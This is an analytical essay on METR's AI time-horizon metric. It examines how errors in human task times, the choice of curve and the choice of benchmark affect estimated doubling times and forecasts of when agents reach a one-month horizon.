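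The human times may be responsible for the flat region. The paper assumes that they are accurate, but on short tasks METR's contractors spent much of their time on instructions. If this overhead varied a lot between tasks, a 20-minute task could be no harder than a 5-minute one with shorter instructions, and the conversion would look flat. A fixed overhead would instead make the curve steeper, because tasks of very different difficulty would have similar recorded times. Separate times for reading and working would show which happened.

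### A level and a stretch

The abilities α in the second model are estimates of how capable each agent is, without conversion into human time. Nguyen and Fithian compared them with METR's horizons by rescaling them with two numbers, u and v:

log₂ h = u + v · α

They chose u and v to match METR's horizons as closely as possible. The fit had an R² of 0.996, so the rescaled abilities account for 99.6% of the variation in METR's log horizons. If those horizons have a typical spread of three doublings, the remaining deviations are typically about 0.2 doublings, or 14%. The abilities matched METR's horizons better than the second model's own time horizons did.

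Nguyen and Fithian conclude that METR's method may inadvertently measure ability rather than the length of task an agent can do half the time. The method's results match ability because the flat region covers only a small part of the suite, while each agent's ability depends on its results on every task. The two measures would differ if the conversion curve were less straight overall.

Raising an agent's ability α by one unit multiplies its odds of success at any given task by about 2.7, however long the task takes people. The numbers u and v convert ability into a time horizon. Raising u by 1 doubles every agent's horizon and leaves the ratios between horizons unchanged. The number v sets how many doublings of human time correspond to one unit of ability. If the ability of the leading agents rises by g units a year, the horizon doubles every 1/(v · g) years, so the doubling time depends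 on v but not on u.

Both numbers come from human times. In the earlier formula for errors in task length, with its constant factor e^a and its exponent b, replacing t with e^a · t^b changes the two numbers to

u' = b · u + a / log 2

v' = b · v

The constant a affects only the level, while b multiplies the stretch and so divides the doubling time. At the typical slope of 0.86, one doubling of the horizon multiplies an agent's odds of success at a given task by about 1.8, so with a doubling time of 207 days, these odds grow 1.8-fold every 207 days. If METR had timed a different group of people, whose times spanned 10% fewer doublings between the easiest and hardest tasks, the odds would still grow at the same rate, but the horizon's doubling time would be 230 days.

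Human times thus set the unit for both the level of the time horizon and its growth. An error in those times that depends on task length changes the number of doublings measured, but not how much the agents improved on the tasks.

Sharing a slope across agents also makes recent horizons less sensitive to errors in the lengths of the long tasks, most of which are only estimated. When every agent has the same slope, the results on all the tasks determine it, including the many shorter tasks that people have actually completed. METR's noise correction had a small effect on Opus 4.6 when all agents shared a slope, which fits this explanation. However, a shared slope assumes that each doubling of human time adds as much difficulty at 16 hours as it does at one hour.

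### Which years the trend line covers

The trend line is a separate fit that uses one horizon and one release date for each model. On TH1, the doubling time was 207 days for models released from 2019 to 2025, but METR's January 2026 table for TH1.1 gives 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

On TH1.1, the 95% interval for models since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. This is just below TH1's interval for the whole series since 2019, which is 162 to 223 days. But TH1's interval for models since 2023, 129 to 211 days, overlaps a good deal with both. METR gave no intervals for models since 2024.

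Individual models have more influence on the fitted growth rate when the window is short. If the horizon of the last model in an evenly spaced series were too long by a factor of two, the fitted growth rate would be about 4% too high with 12 models and 11 doublings, and about 13% too high with seven models and five doublings. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the trend for 2024 and 2025 because they had only seven frontier models for those years. The trend was also unstable. For models released in 2024, the doubling time was 143 days on the full suite but only about three months in an exploratory analysis that left out the SWAA tasks.

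The doubling time also depends on where the trend line starts. On TH1.1, the horizon grew from 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 5 minutes for GPT-4o 14 months later, which is only half a doubling. From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, it then doubled about every 93 days. A trend line that starts in 2024 leaves out the earlier slow growth. From the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the doubling time is about 151 days.

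Human times could have exaggerated this contrast, because the growth after GPT-4o began inside the flat region, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult. Leaving out that region makes recent growth only slightly slower, and still much faster than the long-run trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), from October 2024, is at the upper end of the region and had a horizon of 29 minutes on TH1. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes 13 months later. The doubling time between them is 120 days, compared with 112 days from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5 on the same suite.

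The method for fitting the trend line has mattered less. Kwa and colleagues tried weighted instead of ordinary least squares, different weights for the task families, and estimated training dates instead of release dates, and they describe the results as largely robust. They also found that o3 was significantly above the long-run line (p = 0.006), an early sign that growth might have sped up.

### The date of a one-month horizon

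To find out how much such choices affect a forecast, Kwa and colleagues estimated when AI agents would reach a time horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. They changed one part of the analysis at a time, with 10,000 random variations of each kind, and recalculated the date:

- Three tests resampled the tasks, the runs and the models, to show what would happen with a different selection of each.
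- One varied the method, with or without the weighting of task families and with different strengths of regularisation.
- One added random errors to the task lengths, based on the spread in baseliners' times.

The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The range was narrow because the analysis gave a low probability to growth much slower than one doubling every eight months. (The paper's discussion gives the interval as mid-2028 to mid-2030, while its introduction says mid-2031.)

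A rough calculation shows why random noise in the baselines moves the date so little. The spread between people is a factor of about 2.2. If about 30 tasks determine where an agent's success rate crosses 50%, independent errors of this size shift its horizon by about 15%, or 0.2 doublings. Even if every horizon shifted that much in the same direction, the date would change by only about six weeks.

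The result also depends on where the best agents fall within the suite's range of task lengths. In 2025, o3's horizon of 110 minutes was well inside that range, and the fit was not sensitive to regularisation. A year later, a regularisation setting changed recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and noise in the task lengths may have lengthened Opus 4.6's by more than half. A 20% error in the horizon still shifts the forecast date by only a month or two.

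Kwa and colleagues warned that most of the uncertainty came from future changes to the trend and from differences between the suite and real work. If growth continued at the pace of 2024 and 2025, they expected half the probability of a one-month horizon to fall in 2027 or even late 2026. Press reports put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week (40 hours) in September 2026, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. A working month is 167 hours, about two doublings more, so the trend would reach it around April 2027, more than a year before the start of the 80% interval. If that happens, the interval will have been too narrow because growth sped up by far more than random errors in the human times can explain.

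### Exponential or faster

Extrapolating a trend also requires choosing the shape of the curve. Kwa and colleagues used an exponential, which fitted the horizons of their 12 frontier models with an R² of at least 0.96. A straight line and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a fixed date, both fitted poorly. Kwa and colleagues did not use curves with more parameters, such as a double exponential, because these would probably fit the noise with so few models. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks almost the same as an exponential, so the data could not show whether or when growth would level off.

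Moss tested this on the TH1.1 data with a Bayesian model, which updates prior assumptions with the data. The model estimates the agents' abilities, the tasks' difficulties and the growth in ability over time together. In the model, difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, with a random deviation for each task. If ability grows linearly over time, the horizon therefore grows exponentially. Moss compared a linear trend in ability with three other shapes.

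| Growth in ability | 50% horizon of one month | 50% horizon of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

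The dates are means with 95% credible intervals. The 125-year threshold comes from the forecasting group AI Futures, which uses it for an AI that can automate coding.

All four shapes fitted the existing results about equally well. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differed by at most about six points, which Moss considered too little to choose between them. But their forecasts of when the horizon will reach 125 years range from 2029 to never. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. The data did not move his estimate of that date from his prior assumption, so they contained no information about it.

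The power law allowed for growth either slower or faster than exponential, and the results did not support slower growth. For the linear shape, the doubling time was 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1. This agrees with METR's 131 days (about 4.3 months) for models since 2023, even though Moss estimated everything in one step.

In the comments, a METR researcher pointed out that the horizons go back to GPT-2 in 2019. He expected only the straight line and a power law that bends slightly upwards to fit well over the whole period. Moss then added the older models, and the scores still differed by at most three points. But the longer series has a visible kink, which is hard to fit with a single smooth curve. Moss had wanted to test two straight lines joined at about the time of OpenAI's o1, but the public TH1.1 data did not go back far enough, and he did not test them when he added the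 older data.

One argument for faster-than-exponential growth does not depend on the data. An AI that could do every task experts can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. Kwa and colleagues conclude that if such a system is ever built, the long-term trend will have been faster than exponential. This makes an upward bend plausible at some point but does not show whether it has begun.

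Moss treated the human times as exact because the public data contain only an average for each task. He warned that this made his intervals too narrow, and thought the effect could be large. ErnestScribbler's later reanalysis suggests that the effect on the doubling time is modest, but ErnestScribbler did not test whether uncertain human times could make a straight trend look curved.

The shape of the trend depends on the conversion between human time and difficulty. If ability kept growing linearly but difficulty rose more slowly with task length beyond 30 hours, the horizon would grow faster than exponentially. In Moss's forecasts, the quadratic curve reaches a one-month horizon ten months before the linear one, a gap of 2.3 doublings, or a factor of about five. So if one-month tasks were only as hard for agents as the present trend predicts for tasks of about six days, agents whose ability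 grew steadily would reach a one-month horizon on the same date as the quadratic curve.

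## The same measurement with other benchmarks and other human times

Other benchmarks provide a harder test of METR's trend because both their tasks and their human times come from outside METR. Most of those times are guesses, and they cover a much narrower range than TH1's, where task lengths vary 10,000-fold. As a result, an error that would hardly matter on TH1 can change the doubling time by a factor of two.

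### SWE-bench Verified

The issues in SWE-bench Verified come from large open-source projects such as django and matplotlib, and a program can check every fix. Kwa and colleagues fitted success curves to the published results of six models, from a version of GPT-4 released in November 2023 to OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, as they had for their own tasks. The horizons again grew exponentially, but doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own suite.

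The human times behind the 70-day doubling time are estimates by contractors, who sorted each issue into one of four ranges by how long it would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the codebase. Kwa and colleagues assigned every issue the geometric mean of its range's endpoints. The lowest range, under 15 minutes, has no natural lower end, and their figure of 3.9 minutes for it corresponds to a lower end of one minute.

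To check the guesses, METR ran seven baselines on six of the issues. The four in the lowest range took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

| Annotators' range | Length used for the horizons | Baseliners' average time |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 min | 32.9 min |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 30 min | – |
| 1 to 4 hours | 120 min | 131.6 min |
| Over 4 hours | 480 min | – |

The annotators' time estimates were about right for the longer issues but too low by a factor of eight for the easiest ones. Kwa and colleagues think this explains the steep trend. A weak model solves mainly easy issues, so its horizon comes out far too short if those issues are counted as 4 minutes long instead of 33. A stronger model's horizon is more accurate because it lies among issues whose estimated lengths are roughly right.

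From the lowest range to the 1-to-4-hour range, the annotators' lengths double 4.9 times and the baseliners' times only twice, so b in the formula for length-dependent errors is about 2.5. A doubling time of 70 days in annotators' time then corresponds to about 173 days in baseliners' time, so the error is more than large enough to close the gap between 70 and 143 days. The last column below converts each model's SWE-bench horizon into baseliners' time in the same way.

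| Model | METR's tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Verified, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 min | 0.8 min | 18 min |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.6 min | 1.2 min | 20 min |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 39 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Old) | 18 min | 5.9 min | 39 min |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 29 min | 17 min | 60 min |
| o1 | 39 min | 51 min | 93 min |

Before the conversion, GPT-4's horizon on SWE-bench Verified is one-seventh as long as on METR's tasks, while o1's is slightly longer. After the conversion, five of the six models have horizons 2.1 to 2.7 times as long as on METR's tasks, and GPT-4o's is 4.3 times as long. The remaining difference between the benchmarks is mostly a constant factor, perhaps because the models find the SWE-bench issues easy for their length or saw some of the public fixes in training.

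This supports METR's diagnosis, but the test used only four easy issues, whose times differ tenfold, so a 95% interval for the typical time runs from about 6 minutes to 3 hours. If the typical time were 6 minutes, the conversion would lengthen the doubling time only from 70 days to 78. The typical time would need to be about 25 minutes to give 143 days. The horizons of the two weakest models are also shorter than the shortest task length in the benchmark, so they depend on extrapolating the fitted curve.

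The annotators' estimates may have been right, because they were for someone who knew the codebase, and METR's baseliners did not. METR's pull-request experiment also showed the widest gap between contractors and maintainers on the shortest tasks. Compared with an engineer who knows the codebase, agents may have improved at something closer to the 70-day rate. Both figures can be correct because they refer to people with different knowledge of the code.

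### Nine benchmarks with rougher times

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, extended the comparison beyond software. It used nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many leading models and some way to estimate how long people would take. Few of them had timed anybody, so the human times came from a mixture of sources:

| Benchmark | Source of the human times |
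|---|---|
| OSWorld (using desktop software) | Length of recorded demonstrations |
| WebArena (using websites) | Published records of people doing the tasks |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | Average of two experts' estimates |
| MATH (contest problems) | Thomas Kwa's own times on a sample, with 24 of 28 answers correct |
| LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles) | Kwa's recollection of his typical times: 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard |
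| Mock AIME (a three-hour maths contest) | A guess at how contestants should divide their time |
| Video-MME (questions about videos) | Length of the video |

Kwa needed a separate method for Tesla's driver-assistance software. He converted the average distance between disengagements, the moments when the human driver takes over, into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. If these speeds were too high by the same proportion for every software version, the horizons would be too short but their growth rate would stay the same.

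#### Horizons from a single score

METR's usual method requires an agent's results on individual tasks, but most benchmarks publish only an overall score. One score cannot determine both the horizon h and the slope β, so METR fixed β at 0.6 per doubling of task length, the average slope on its own suite (about 0.86 with natural logarithms). It then found the h for which the predicted average score matched the real one. For multiple-choice questions, it also allowed for a 1/n chance of guessing correctly among n options.

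METR tested the shortcut on its own suite, where it could calculate the horizons both ways. The two estimates differed by less than a factor of two, and usually by less than 25%. That is a small error for a method that ignores which tasks an agent solved, but the test favours the shortcut because the fixed slope came from the same suite.

A wrong slope causes a larger error on a benchmark where β is different. On a benchmark made up entirely of 20-minute tasks, an agent that scores 50% has a 20-minute horizon whatever the slope. If a later model scores 95%, its horizon is 10 hours with a slope of 0.6 but 1 hour 50 minutes with a slope of 1.2. Assuming 0.6 when the correct slope is 1.2 therefore gives nearly five doublings instead of two and a half, which halves the measured doubling time even though every human time is correct.

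On LiveCodeBench, the true slope is much steeper than 0.6. When METR used only overall scores, the trend came out too steep because the method converted o4-mini's high score into a far longer horizon than the model had. So METR estimated the slope from the data for benchmarks that published separate scores for easy, medium and hard questions.

#### Counting human failures on a maths contest

METR also treated failed human attempts differently than it had on its own suite. Where it had human success rates, it set a task's length to the total time that randomly chosen people would spend on it, one after another, until one succeeded. On OSWorld, where people succeeded 72% of the time, this made every task 38% longer, which changed the level of the time horizons but not their growth rate.

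Adjusting for the chance of success had a much larger effect on growth on the maths contest. Kwa assumed that the longest of the 15 questions takes five times as long as the shortest, which for a 180-minute exam means about 5 to 24 minutes. He then adjusted for a strong contestant's chance of getting each question right, which falls from 98% on the first to 10% on the last. This widened the range of lengths to about 5 minutes to 4 hours, or 5.6 doublings instead of 2.3.

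The same improvement in an agent's scores therefore produces about 2.4 times as many doublings. Mock AIME has one of the fastest trends in the study, with a doubling time of about three months. Without the adjustment, the doubling time would be roughly seven months if the models' horizons were spread across the whole range. Failed attempts affect the doubling time far less on TH1, because its task lengths cover many more doublings.

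#### Levels and doubling times across domains

Horizons for science questions, maths contests, programming puzzles and METR's own software tasks ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes, with doubling times of two to six months. METR's suite was in the middle. The human times are rough, so measurement error may explain as much of the threefold spread in doubling times as real differences in progress do.

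Time horizons for computer use by screen or web page were 40 to 100 times shorter than those of the other group but grew at a similar rate. METR put the lag at about two years. A gap of 50 times is 5.6 doublings, so a two-year lag corresponds to a doubling every 4.3 months. Better human times would not close the gap. Even if the demonstrations on OSWorld were five times as fast as an ordinary person's first attempt, correcting for that would still leave a gap of ten times. A more likely cause is that the models were bad at pointing, since OSWorld reports inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures examined.

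Tesla's software improved far more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. An error in the human time is unlikely to explain the difference, because an hour of driving takes anyone about an hour. But the comparison has other problems, because drivers may switch the software on only when they expect it to cope, and METR thought that Waymo, whose data it could not get, was probably far ahead of Tesla.

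Some benchmarks did not give a meaningful horizon. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would give it a horizon of over 1,000 minutes, but this treats video length as human time, and a person with a video player doesn't need to watch the whole video. METR excluded a benchmark if more than half the models had a slope below 0.25, which means that doubling the human time raises the odds of failure by less than 28%. Price was no better than video length as a measure of difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, o1's success rate had no significant relation to what the job paid.

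METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential. But all except one of its data sources were benchmarks, and people tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. Kwa later wrote in a note for METR that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world, a task not taken from a benchmark, was only about two minutes.

### Cyber tasks and expert estimates

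The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built its own suite of cybersecurity tasks and collected its own human times. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) assigns each task the time a cyber expert would need. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the times for the rest. By comparison, about 70% of the tasks in METR's TH1.1 have measured times.

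AISI reports 80% horizons and stops each attempt after 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks over about the same period, also at the 80% threshold.

The AISI and METR suites have nearly the same growth rate, despite using different tasks and different experts. But both rely mostly on estimates for their longest tasks. AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and few of them have human baselines. Its doubling time of 4.7 months means that time horizons doubled 3.2 times in the 15 months or so before February 2026. If experts had overestimated the long tasks by a factor of two relative to the short ones, time horizons would have doubled only 2.2 times, and the doubling time would be about 6.8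 months. It would take a similar error to lengthen METR's doubling time of 4.2 months as much.

AISI's estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. That range seems too narrow as a measure of the uncertainty, since a few months of further results had lowered the estimate from the 8 months AISI gave in November 2025.

The suite then became too easy for the newest models. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. The longest task is 12 hours, so the data do not show where these models' success rates start to fall, and timing more experts on the same tasks would not help. Without the token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate horizons. The limit keeps the models comparable, but it also hides some of the recent models' progress, because they gain the most from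 extra tokens.

### Naam's objection from real research tasks

AI companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed at the work researchers give them. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares these data with forecasts based on METR's horizons. He reports an 80% horizon of 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google, where the forecasts are 41 times as long. Google published figures for a single period, so his claim that real horizons grow more slowly depends only on OpenAI's data.

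OpenAI described its method in September 2026. An AI classifier decides whether an agent succeeded, and task length is the estimated time a person would take. The analysis excludes sessions with uncertain outcomes. In November, OpenAI reported that the success rate had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

These four percentages are enough for a rough success curve in each month, if the typical lengths in the two groups are 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

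| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 133 min | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

The 80% horizon barely moved, which agrees with Naam, but the 50% horizon grew faster than METR's long-run trend. The two differ because agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve. The 80% figures in the table are less reliable than the 50% figures because they extrapolate the curve from tasks of several hours down to a quarter of an hour. Still, the calculation suggests that much of the slow growth comes from using an 80% threshold.

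#### Could the human times explain it?

Different human baselines could explain much of the difference in level. A researcher at OpenAI knows the code and the project, while METR's task lengths are the times a capable newcomer would need. The gap at the 50% threshold is also smaller than the one Naam reports. He cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If that is a 50% horizon, it is 14 to 18 times OpenAI's 133 minutes. This is within the range METR found when it compared its contractors with its maintainers, where the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. But that range comes from tasks that took maintainers 5 to 20 minutes, and it may not apply to longer work.

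Assuming an engineer who already knows the codebase is a poor explanation for the slower growth in OpenAI's data. On SWE-bench Verified, task lengths based on that assumption made the trend steeper than METR's, so the assumption would need to have the opposite effect in OpenAI's data. The way OpenAI estimated task lengths might still contribute to the slower growth. If its estimates tended to be too low for long tasks, an agent's progress from short to long tasks would look slower than it was.

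#### Could the choice of tasks explain it?

Researchers choose which tasks to give an agent, and their choices change as agents improve. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed, so better choices about what to delegate may account for part of the rise. The real growth would then be slower than the reported growth, which would strengthen Naam's case.

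Success rates differ greatly by kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates from August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. A change in the mix of tasks could therefore move the average by several points, but only an extreme change could produce the whole rise from 23% to 46%. Even if researchers had moved from serving models to users (25% success) to monitoring training runs (79%), they would have had to switch over 40% of all their tasks.

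Selection can also hide progress. OpenAI found that between January and August its researchers delegated more high-level and longer work. If tasks with the same estimated length became harder for agents, the success rates would understate how much the agents had improved. On the October curve, if every task were as hard as one twice as long, success on two-to-four-hour tasks would fall from 46% to 35%.

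A drop of that size would be enough to hide most of the growth that Naam finds missing. The forecasts he criticises convert Epoch AI's general capability index into horizons, at about five index points per doubling. Epoch measured growth of 14 points a year, or one doubling every 4.3 months, so the forecasts rise by only about one doubling from June to October. That is too little to separate slower progress from a change in what researchers delegate. A fairer test would give the same agents a fixed sample of OpenAI's tasks each month and time both OpenAI's researchers and METR's contractors on them.
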